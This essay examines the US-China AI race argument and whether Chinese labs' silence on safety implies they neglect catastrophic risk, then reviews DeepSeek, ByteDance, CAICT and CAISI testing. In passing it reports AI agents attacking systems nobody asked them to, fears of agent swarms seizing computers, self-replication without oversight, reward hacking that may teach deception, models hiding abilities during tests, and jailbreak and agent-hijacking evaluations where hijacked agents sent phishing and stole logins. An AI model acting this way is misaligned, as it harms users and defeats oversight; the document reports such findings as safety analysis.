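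Two days later, Johnson ruled out a moratorium because of China, telling reporters that losing the edge would have "serious national security implications for every American family". In the remarks quoted in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he gave no reason why China would keep going if the United States slowed down, and did not mention how Chinese labs handle safety. He may have thought the point too obvious to need support. But he also said that Trump and Xi needed to "make commitments to one another" about AI, so he apparently thought China was capable of making them.

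Johnson was willing to let the companies slow down by themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said, and on CNN he pointed out that they could halt their work at any time. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, similarly said the major labs should pace development without government intervention. This position is hard to reconcile with the warning about China, because a voluntary slowdown would shrink the American lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Johnson could reply that companies can speed up again faster than Congress can repeal a law. That would be a reason to prefer a flexible slowdown, but it would not show that any slowdown lets China win.

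Trump rejected the first step of the race argument, that AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that on 14 September he called the fear that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax. *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (2026) quotes his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and reports his view that China would gain most from an American slowdown. He added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Anyone who agrees with Trump about the danger has no reason to be troubled by the Chinese labs' silence, since on this view the labs are right not to worry about AI escaping control.

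Bessent also emphasized the consequences of losing. In June he said that the biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). At an event hosted by the website Breitbart in September, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports a starker version, that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins.

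Warnings like these support the second step of the race argument, that it is too dangerous for the United States to slow down unless China does. They don't support the third step, that China will not slow down, because how bad it would be to lose the race is not evidence about whether China would agree to slow down if the United States did too.

Bessent did not act as though the third step were settled. About a week after the Breitbart event, *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that he was open to discussing shared AI risks with China. On 20 September he proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He kept chip export controls out of the talks. The resulting dialogue, which he described in New York in November, included communication about serious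 incidents but no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

### The policies that people drew from the same premise

All of these speakers treat China as a rival that could overtake the United States, but they draw very different policies from this.

| Speaker and date | Ground given about China | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, early 2025 | AI's economic and military value; no common law | Export controls, with part of the resulting lead spent on safety |
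| Chhabra, December 2025 | The Party's drive for dominance | Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI's value; no enforcement | Chip controls, to buy democracies time |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Missing safety publications and poor test results, among other grounds | Tighter export controls; talks with Chinese experts on safety |
| Bessent, June to November 2026 | None; stressed the cost of losing | Staying ahead, with talks on shared risks |
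| Johnson, September 2026 | None; stressed the cost of losing | No moratorium; companies regulate themselves |
| Trump, September 2026 | None; called the danger a hoax | No guardrails |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first | A slowdown, with export controls and an attempt at coordination with China |
| House committees, November 2026 | Dependence, copying of American models and hacking ability | An American alternative, tracking of Chinese models and penalties for copying |

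Only one row of the table mentions missing publications, as one of several grounds. The speakers' policies seem to depend much more on how dangerous they think AI is and how much they trust government to regulate it. Johnson and Amodei both fear a Chinese lead, for example, but in November Amodei proposed legislation including speed limits on AI development, while Johnson wanted Congress not to interfere.

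Amodei thought in early 2025 that the United States might get two years ahead and spend six months of that lead making its own models safe. This plan lets the country be careful without China's agreement, which is why export controls appeal so much to people worried about both AI and China. But the plan requires a long lead. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", so six months of extra care might have used up most of it.

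Amodei also changed his mind about slowing down. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", and hoped for a slight slowdown at most. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems no one had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computers.

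Neither reason concerns Chinese labs. Amodei changed his view of American policy, despite the labs' silence on safety, because he had come to think AI was more dangerous.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators can verify the companies' promises. Second, companies in democracies agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this is possible and verifiable. In the essay, he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

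In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) kept both parts of this position. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he thought the industry had to slow down enough to be safe, and he wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He accepted the race argument's premise that China would not stop, but rejected its conclusion that the United States cannot slow down.

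### Objections to the claims about China

Some critics think Americans make confident claims about China on little evidence. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he calls Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

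He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's warning that AI may escape human control while treating an American lead in AI as a source of American power. If AI became powerful enough to make every other kind of strength irrelevant, Bauschard asks, why assume the United States would still control it? Amodei's plan addresses this, since he wants the lead to give American companies time to make their models controllable. Bauschard has a stronger point about China's response. An overwhelming American advantage might make Chinese leaders feel they had to race harder.

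Other critics challenged the prediction that China would keep going. In an online forum discussion of *The Adolescence of Technology*, one reader pointed out that Amodei refuses to assume that disaster from AI is inevitable but is quite sure that a slowdown will fail. The reader thought that whether countries could cooperate was about as hard to predict as whether AI would turn out safe, and asked how anyone knew that rivals would refuse if a coalition of countries seriously bargained with them.

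Another reader replied that governments could disguise AI systems by spreading them over many places, and did not expect an immediate slowdown to last more than 5 to 10 years. The first reader answered that this might be true of running AI systems, but training a powerful one takes a huge number of chips, and factories and data centres are hard to hide. They were arguing about whether each country could check on the other, which is the weakest point in Amodei's January argument, and more Chinese system cards would not have settled that for either of them.

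American beliefs about Chinese AI have also been wrong or quickly gone out of date. When DeepSeek released R1, many people concluded that a Chinese company had built for $6 million what had cost American companies billions. Amodei told ChinaTalk that they were overreacting, perhaps because they associated China with cheap goods. He said the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year, and DeepSeek's model fitted that trend. By November 2026 the chairmen of the House committees were warning that Americans had made the opposite mistake by assuming that Chinese models were safely six months behind. They said this was no longer true in critical areas such as cybersecurity.

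Amodei's secondhand report that China had little interest in safety talks also looks out of date. In November 2026 he applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much less than a slowdown, and China may have agreed to it for its own reasons. But anyone who assumed the earlier lack of interest would last would not have expected it.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, suggested testing the prediction directly. Before the September talks, it urged the two governments to discuss loss of control and to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. It granted that this might seem "a fool's errand" and did not expect a treaty, but it saw signs of an opening and thought it more foolish not to try. The talks led to a dialogue in which, according to Bessent, the two governments can exchange practices for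 testing advanced models before release, but they did not produce an agreement to slow down. Most Chinese labs have published very little about such testing.

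## When is silence evidence?

A lab's silence is evidence that it does no serious work on catastrophic risk only if a lab that did such work would probably have published something about it, and Americans would probably have heard. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is true only when the evidence would be missing either way. Someone who looks around a living room and sees no elephant has excellent evidence that none is there, but seeing no flea is almost no evidence that the room has no fleas, because fleas are easy to miss.

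### Would Americans have heard?

Historians often argue from silence, and philosophers have tried to work out when such arguments are justified. *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead 2018) examines a Victorian example. The church historian Eusebius listed and quoted many early Christian writings, but did not say that Papias, a second-century bishop, knew the Gospels of Luke and John. The critic Walter Cassels concluded from this that Papias did not know them, and that they either did not exist yet or had no authority.

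Milstead tests the argument with three questions from the philosopher Timothy McGrew. If the event happened, how likely is it that the author noticed? If he noticed, how likely is he to have written it down? If he wrote it down, how likely is it that the record survived and that historians today know about it? Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly the chance that historians would have a report.

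If each answer is 90%, the chance of a report is 73%, and a historian who started at even odds and finds no report should become 79% confident that the event did not happen. If each answer is 67%, each step is still more likely than not, but the chance of a report is only 30%. The missing report is then weak evidence, and the historian should end up less than 60% confident.

Another weakness of Cassels's argument is that it depends on two authors. Papias had to notice that the Gospels had authority and write about it, and his writing had to survive. Eusebius then had to notice what Papias wrote and write about it, and that writing had to survive too. If each of these six steps had a 60% chance of happening, the historian ends up at about 51%, almost exactly where he started.

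Americans who rely on an index, a count or a news story about Chinese labs are in a similar position. They see safety results only if a lab tests its models and publishes what it finds, and a researcher or journalist then finds the results and passes them on.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examines the everyday version of this reasoning in his essay *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In a column for the Illinois Times, he describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly in two decades, saying he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen, but the news had given the decline little coverage. By contrast, people who have not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely assume that it is still standing.

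Goldberg thinks this reasoning is reliable enough to give knowledge when five conditions hold. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* explains them with the example of a woman in Manhattan who hears a rumour that Canada has declared war on the United States:

- Some source, such as a newspaper, tends to report on matters of this kind.
- The source reliably discovers and publishes them.
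- Enough time has passed for it to do so.
- She has not come across a report.
- She would have come across one if the source had published it.

She can reject the rumour. But the same reasoning misleads a white worker in 1980s Detroit who hears that police treat his Black neighbours unjustly and dismisses the claim because he assumes the local paper would have reported it. He has seen as little coverage as she has, but his newspaper does not reliably report on how police treat Black residents.

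A Chinese lab can report on its own tests, but the main dispute is whether it reliably does. Timing also matters, because most of the safety results SemiAnalysis found came out after launch, and someone who stopped looking on launch day would have missed them.

The last condition can fail when a lab publishes in Chinese, because the document may never reach an American senator. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that evidence has to spread beyond the source that first finds it. For example, a global news agency depends on its field reporters, and national agencies depend on the global one. Similarly, somebody who reads Chinese has to notice a Chinese safety document, translate it and interest an American outlet in it. If the translator renders *anquan* as "security", people searching for work on catastrophic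 risk could still miss it.

Prominent documents are easier for foreign readers to find and understand. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their main technical reports in English, and newsletters such as AI Safety in China cover Chinese safety work for foreign readers. Specialists would almost certainly notice a long system card for a leading model, but they could miss a conference talk or a few sentences in a Chinese product announcement.

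### How far silence should move a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard mathematical rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, use it to separate good arguments from silence from bad ones. Applied to a lab, with "serious" meaning that it does serious private work on catastrophic risk, the rule in odds form is:

P(not serious | silent) / P(serious | silent) = [P(not serious) / P(serious)] × [P(silent | not serious) / P(silent | serious)]

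The left side is the odds that the lab is not serious, given its silence. The first fraction on the right is those odds before anyone considered the silence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable silence is from a lab that is not serious than from one that is.

If the ratio is 1, silence should not change anyone's mind. Young and colleagues give Bertrand Russell's example of a teapot orbiting the Sun, too small to detect from Earth. Astronomers would see nothing whether or not the teapot was there, so seeing nothing is not evidence either way.

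To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose someone starts at even odds that a lab does serious private safety work, and thinks a lab that does none would stay silent 97% of the time. The other 3% allows for a careless lab that publishes something superficial.

Suppose a lab that is not serious would stay silent 97% of the time, and a serious lab only 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.97 divided by 0.20, or 4.85. Starting from even odds, silence implies a probability of about 83% that the lab is not serious. If a serious lab would stay silent 80% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.21 and the probability to about 55%. The lab's behavior is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how often serious labs stay silent.

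Silence from several labs is stronger evidence than silence from one only if the labs' decisions are at least partly independent. Suppose that five labs are silent, and that either all of them do serious work or none does. If each decides independently whether to publish, the likelihood ratios multiply, and the 55% rises to about 72%. But if one shared cause, such as pressure from the same regulator, would make all five publish or all five stay silent, the other four labs add no evidence and the figure stays at 55%.

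| Chance that a serious lab stays silent | Likelihood ratio | "Not serious" after one silent lab | After five independent silences | After five silences with one shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.85 | 83% | over 99.9% | 83% |
| 50% | 1.94 | 66% | 96% | 66% |
| 80% | 1.21 | 55% | 72% | 55% |

The language barrier weakens silence as evidence, just as a lab's own reticence does. Suppose a lab that is serious about safety publishes safety work half the time, and one that isn't never does. If Americans start at even odds and hear about everything that is published, a lab's silence should raise their probability that it isn't serious to 66%. If they hear about only 60% of what is published, they will hear nothing from a serious lab 70% of the time, and silence should raise that probability only to about 58%.

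Counting publications does not show how often serious labs stay silent. If half of all labs were serious and only 20% of those stayed silent, about 58% of all labs would be silent. Before autumn 2026, the share of Chinese labs that were silent was much higher. This might mean that few of them are serious or that serious ones rarely publish, and readers can't tell which from the count alone without knowing something about why the labs are silent.

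Anyone who draws conclusions from a lab's silence should also use the most specific description of what the lab did. Counting only Zhipu's missing framework ignores its worrying hacking scores and its reassuring staged release, which are also evidence about how it treats risk.

The race argument depends on a prediction about whether China would slow down, and even a large change in belief about Chinese labs' private safety work may barely affect that prediction. To use illustrative numbers again, someone might think there is a 90% chance that China would refuse a slowdown if its labs do no serious safety work, and a 70% chance if they do. Starting from even odds about the labs, that person puts the overall chance of refusal at 80%. If five independent silences raise the probability that the labs do no serious work to 72%, the chance of refusal rises only to about 84%. Most of the person's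 confidence that China would refuse comes from beliefs unrelated to the silence.

### Why withheld information can look like bad news

Silence is more suspicious when the silent party had a reason to speak. Young and colleagues think that a source who wants people to believe a claim, but also wants or needs to be accurate, will often say nothing if the claim is false. That is why a person who doesn't answer a partner's question about an affair looks guilty. An innocent person would want to deny it and could do so honestly.

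They tested this idea on 325 British participants, who read dialogues about a politician ignoring a question about his government's tax reforms. When the question was whether the reforms had made the country richer, participants took his silence as a sign that the reforms had not. They drew stronger conclusions if he was the finance minister rather than a junior politician who might not know the answer, and if someone asked him in Parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than in the street.

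A lab's silence is stronger evidence about its safety practices when the lab has something to gain by persuading outsiders that it is careful. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not return the Future of Life Institute's survey. If they wanted a good grade and feared that outsiders would expose a false answer, their silence suggests that truthful answers would have earned a poor one. It is much weaker evidence of that if they did not care what a foreign nonprofit thought.

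Grossman and Milgrom each developed a more general economic argument for reading silence as bad news in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* considers a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer. The salesman may hide facts but can't lie, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume that the withheld information is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by revealing everything.

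Suppose, for example, that four labs have tested their models' safety and scored 90, 70, 50 and 30 out of 100. Outsiders know that each lab has a score but not what it is. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that each lab scored the average, 60, so the labs with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. Outsiders then assume that the two silent labs average 40, so the lab with 50 publishes as well. Only the lab with 30 is still silent, and outsiders can infer its score as clearly as if it had published.

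If this reasoning applied to Chinese labs, their silence would count heavily against them. Experimental evidence also suggests that people tend to be too trusting of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple game in which players with private information disclosed it when it was good and withheld it when it was bad. Many of the players on the receiving end were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen, unless they got repeated feedback. So Americans who are suspicious of silent labs are not making an obvious mistake, but their inference does depend on Milgrom's assumptions holding.

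One of these is that disclosure is free. Verrecchia (1983) showed that when disclosure has a cost, companies disclose only if their news is good enough to be worth it. The higher the cost, the better the news has to be (Richardson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

Suppose that, for each of the four labs, publishing is equivalent to losing 15 points. The lab with 90 publishes, and so does the lab with 70 once outsiders assume that the three silent labs average 50. But the lab with 50 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 35, while silence gives it 40. If the loss were 25 points, the lab with 70 would stay silent too, and outsiders who assumed the worst about every silent lab would badly underestimate a fairly good one.

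Richarson adds Verrecchia's later result that withholding information hurts a company more when the information is more precise, which lowers the threshold for disclosing it. Tests for catastrophic risk are not very precise. A model may fail to help with a weapon because it can't, because the testers prompted it badly, or because it hid its ability. A lab loses less by withholding such a result than by withholding, say, its annual profits.

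The cost of disclosure may also fall over time. In teaching slides on Verrecchia's 1983 paper, Zhu suggests that this could explain why companies report some figures late. A lab might likewise wait to publish its findings about a model until it has released a newer one, although Chinese labs' late results could have more ordinary causes, such as slow paperwork.

Milgrom's argument also fails when the audience doesn't know whether there is anything to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives this as one reason managers might withhold information that their competitors could not use. If shareholders don't know whether a manager has news, one with bad news can keep quiet and look like one with no news. Shareholders should still value the company somewhat lower when its manager is silent, but they can't assume the worst.

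When a Chinese lab publishes nothing, outsiders are in the position of Dye's shareholders. They cannot tell whether the lab ran no tests, ran tests that went badly, or ran tests that went well and decided that publishing was not worth the trouble. People who argue from silence usually conclude that there were no tests. But Milgrom's theory concerns people who have information and withhold it, so in its plain form it implies that the lab ran tests and got bad results. Both conclusions are worrying, but a lab that ran no tests may be unaware of a danger that bad results would have revealed.

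Which exception applies also matters. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models both exceptions for a company whose investors have some private information. When investors know that the manager is informed but disclosure is costly, the manager discloses more often as the company's shares become easier to trade. When investors are unsure whether the manager knows anything, the same change can make disclosure less common. So more attention from markets won't necessarily lead Chinese labs to disclose their safety results.

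Finally, the theory assumes everyone agrees on what counts as good news. But a hacking score like Zhipu's can both alarm safety researchers and attract customers. A lab whose model did poorly on the same test might hide the result because it makes the model look weak, even though the result would reassure people worried about catastrophic risk.

### How often would a serious Chinese lab stay silent?

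Whether silence is evidence depends on why Chinese labs say so little about safety. There are at least five possible reasons, and the evidence for some of them is thin.

Companies may think it unwise to tell the Chinese public or government that their products could be dangerous. Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that experts see official vigilance about AI threats as a reason for companies to be discreet, since the companies fear eroding market confidence. Sarah Sun, who directs the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, contrasted Chinese companies with OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish risk reports partly to support their fundraising. A Chinese company that did the same might have trouble getting a risky model past regulators and investors.

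A lab may be doing serious safety work but keeping it private because of official sensitivity. That sensitivity might silence a serious lab more than a careless one, because the serious lab would find more to worry about. But the subject is not taboo, since Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published research that warned AI systems might copy themselves onto other machines without human oversight and singled out versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Official sensitivity also explains missing bad results better than missing good ones, because a lab could presumably announce that its model had passed a test without frightening anyone.

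Some companies may say little about safety simply because they keep a low profile. The best evidence for this concerns DeepSeek. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a closed-door investor meeting in May 2026 showed how devoted the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is to building AGI. A founder who discusses his main ambition in private might treat safety the same way, whether or not his company works on it. But DeepSeek publishes plenty about how it builds its models, so it is quiet only about some subjects. Zhipu had a website advertising the security flaws its models had found, which a company avoiding attention would be unlikely to do. Keeping a low profile is compatible with serious safety work, but it probably explains little of the silence outside DeepSeek.

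A lab might also report its safety work to regulators instead of the public. The filings it must make before launch give officials information that outsiders don't see, but they may not cover every kind of safety work. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. People close to the regulators told them that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Chemical, biological and similar misuse received comparatively little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities.

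Private filings are a good explanation for missing reports on content moderation but a poor one for missing reports on catastrophic risk. A lab could do serious work on catastrophic risk and share it only with the government, but Graylin and colleagues give reason to doubt that many labs were doing this. Their evidence comes mostly from unnamed contacts at one conference and predates the steps that Tencent, DeepSeek and others took in autumn 2026, but it is still much more direct than a missing report.

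A Chinese lab may also stay silent because nobody in China rewards it for publishing. American companies write system cards partly for investors, customers, journalists and politicians who ask about catastrophic risk. DeepSeek has less need to reassure them. According to Graylin and colleagues, the company is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model, and owes its valuation to its status as a national champion and the expectation of state support. With few people asking, a lab that takes safety seriously could easily run tests without publishing the results.

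This explanation is probably getting weaker. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs earn little at home from text models and general assistants, and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. Foreign business customers may want safety documents. Alibaba and Tencent are also lobbying to get off American lists of restricted or risky companies, which gives them a reason to look responsible in Washington. This may have been why Tencent then published the most detailed Chinese system card, though there is no direct evidence of a connection.

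The fifth explanation makes serious private safety work less likely. If the labs are fast followers that leave the hard safety research to American companies, as Martin Chorzempa suggests, they have little to publish because they have done little. A shortage of computing power would encourage this. Several people told Graylin and colleagues that American chip restrictions leave Chinese labs with fewer resources for testing, and that labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners. Chinese companies have a motive to say this because they want the restrictions lifted, but it is also a damaging admission.

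These explanations affect different terms in Bayes' rule. Official sensitivity, low-profile habits and a missing audience are reasons for a serious lab to stay silent, so they bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1 and make silence weaker evidence. Fast following is a reason to think the labs are not serious, so it changes the prior odds. Reporting to regulators partly does both, since the filing system gives labs a private channel and people who know the system say catastrophic risk is not its main subject.

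For the years before autumn 2026, 70% to 90% seems a fair guess for the chance that a serious Chinese lab would have stayed silent. DeepSeek's reported evaluation appears to be a case of testing without publication, but one case can't establish a rate. Starting from even odds, this range implies a 52% to 58% probability that a silent lab was not serious. Adding more silent labs raises that probability only modestly, because the labs share the same regulators and much of the same domestic market. Their silences are still partly independent, since they have different owners and customers, and Zhipu was more open with outside evaluators than DeepSeek and Alibaba were.

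Someone may still reasonably believe that most of these labs did little serious work. Suppose the accounts from Chorzempa and from Graylin and colleagues persuade a person to start out 80% confident of this instead of 50%. If a serious lab would stay silent 80% of the time, silence raises that person's confidence to 83%. Someone who started at 50% and thought that serious labs rarely keep quiet could also reach 83%, but would be relying on missing documents, while the first person would be relying mainly on people who had talked to the Chinese industry.

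The chance that a serious lab stays silent should be estimated at less than 70% to 90% in the future. Tencent has shown that a major Chinese company can publish outside tests for frontier risks, and other labs can copy its format. If that chance falls to 50%, someone who starts at even odds that a lab isn't serious should move to 66% when the lab stays silent. A lab that publishes nothing about catastrophic risk with its next flagship model will deserve more suspicion than it would have a year earlier.

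## What do Chinese labs do about these risks in practice?

Chinese frontier labs do more work on catastrophic risk than they publish, but probably much less than the leading American companies. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for dangerous abilities in private, ByteDance has a new department that works on weapons risks, and a state-linked institute has examined models from at least three labs. But the safeguards on the labs' released models often fail when outsiders attack them. This evidence about what the labs have built and whom they have hired should outweigh their silence, which we can't interpret without guessing how often a careful lab would keep quiet.

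### Private testing at DeepSeek

On 16 September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks and kept the results private. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that carried the story, the evaluations focused on offensive hacking and on self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other machines.

The sourcing is thin. MEXC attributes the story to one person familiar with the matter, and Chang and Hsiao attribute it to unnamed sources. DeepSeek did not comment or disclose which models it had tested, when, or what it found. The source may have been an insider who wanted the company to look responsible, and the story doesn't show whether the testing was a month of careful work or a single afternoon's.

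What DeepSeek chose to test for is more informative. Chinese regulators do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, discussed this in an interview featured in ChinAI, political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter. Regulation of frontier AI mainly relies on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". So if the newspaper's source is right, DeepSeek tested for a danger close to loss of control although no rule required it to.

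The day after the newspaper story, Nature published DeepSeek's paper on how it trained R1, and this version included a safety report. DeepSeek had tested R1 on public and in-house sets of harmful requests, in several languages and with jailbreaking attacks. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as better when a separate risk control system screened the conversation. It also acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce workable plans for making explosives, and that anyone could retrain the public model in ways that weaken its protections.

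These are frank admissions, but they came eight months after DeepSeek released the weights. The tests mostly measured whether R1 refuses harmful requests, and did not cover the self-replication that the newspaper's source described. People who download the model do not get DeepSeek's risk control system.

DeepSeek's work against reward hacking by agents may matter for loss of control, because a system that learns to cheat on its tasks may also learn to deceive the people who check its work. But an agent that cheats is a bad product, so DeepSeek would have a reason to fix the problem even if it had never thought about catastrophic risks.

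### Staff and resources

ByteDance has made the clearest investment in safety. In October 2026 the Chinese newspaper The Paper reported on an internal email about a new Model-Alignment & Preparedness department at Seed, the company's AI lab. Yan Lin leads it and reports to the head of Seed, Wu Yonghui, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The department takes in the existing Responsible AI team and some employees from the Chat team. It will run safety evaluations, train models to behave as intended and monitor risks. Its work includes keeping agents within the limits people have authorized and addressing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

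Seed then advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed promised the team computing capacity comparable to what its frontier-model teams get, and said it would seek independent testing. Companies often make such promises about resources in job advertisements, but keeping this one would require Seed to take capacity from other work, because Chinese labs are short of chips.

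A department's name proves little by itself. In August ByteDance reportedly formed another department, for AI data and safety, and put a former TikTok executive in charge. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists its work as finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data, but an American counting safety departments would still include it.

The other labs' safety teams seem to be small. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) estimates that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. If so, the ten researchers ByteDance wants to hire would equal or outnumber the alignment staff of a typical Chinese lab.

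Many Chinese labs buy the practice tasks on which they train agents from outside vendors, and a badly made task can teach a model to cheat. Employees told CMLKevin and Sun, who run an AI safety community in China, that the labs put too few people on checking these tasks, partly because project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities. Several labs had shown direct interest in having someone else do the checking. CMLKevin and Sun are well placed to know about the shortage because lab employees often take their courses, but they also had a reason to stress it, since they were asking for donations and investment to send their own staff into the labs.

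### Official tests with the names removed

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. In July 2025 it released assessments of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model a controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium and two high.

These tests measured how safely models write code. CAICT concluded that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to AI Safety in China. American testers have reached a similar conclusion about several Chinese models, but CAICT, unlike them, has no obvious interest in making Chinese companies look bad.

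CAICT anonymizes most of the results it reports. For instance, it wrote that the rate of harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 tripled under attack, but it did not name the model. The July tally still shows that at least five of Alibaba's nine models were rated medium or high, because only four of the 15 models did better than medium. It doesn't show how DeepSeek did, since its two models could have been the best or the worst of the 15.

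Even specialists can overlook these tests. Ding noticed that the original benchmark covered subjects such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", while an update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. He concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, and repeated the point in ChinAI when he translated half of a CAICT report on AI governance. He later wrote that he had been wrong, because he had missed the detailed assessments of coding models. He had drawn a false conclusion from not seeing them, even though he reads Chinese and had singled out this benchmark as one to follow.

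Chinese officials may know a lot about which models are dangerous, while outsiders can't tell which companies their evidence is about. Keeping the ratings anonymous may make companies more willing to take part, but it also removes much of the pressure to improve, since a company won't lose customers over a bad rating they can't trace to it.

Some official testing covers content rather than catastrophic risk. When CAICT reported a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it named DeepSeek's R1 and said that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. CAICT later added loss of control to its benchmark.

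The American government has also kept test results to itself. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested R1 within a week of its release. The results went unpublished for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do. The government's silence during that time did not mean that it had not tested R1.

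### How well the safeguards hold

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. The jailbreaking result that Anthropic later cited, 94% compliance for DeepSeek against 8% for the American models, comes from this evaluation. CAISI also tested for hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions divert an agent from its user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details.

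CAISI is not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said its report made clear that "American AI dominates". But politics is unlikely to explain such wide gaps, and testers outside government have found similar weaknesses.

*Security Stress Test* (2026), by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, reported in May that the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The more damaging finding is that an older, already public attack worked on the new model without any changes. DeepSeek could have found this weakness by trying that attack, so either it did not check or it released the model anyway.

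Better protection may have been possible. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong) reports that Huawei worked with Zhejiang University on a version of R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. Huawei is describing its own product, but the claim suggests that DeepSeek's results reflect priorities as much as any lack of Chinese expertise.

Zhipu has done better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) called the model's safeguards and security "mixed". The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and none of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often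 than American ones.

Zhipu had published no results of its own on safeguards or hijacking for GLM-5.2, although the model was probably harder to hijack than other open models. Anyone who assumed that a silent lab must be hiding bad results would have been too pessimistic about hijacking, though roughly right about biology.

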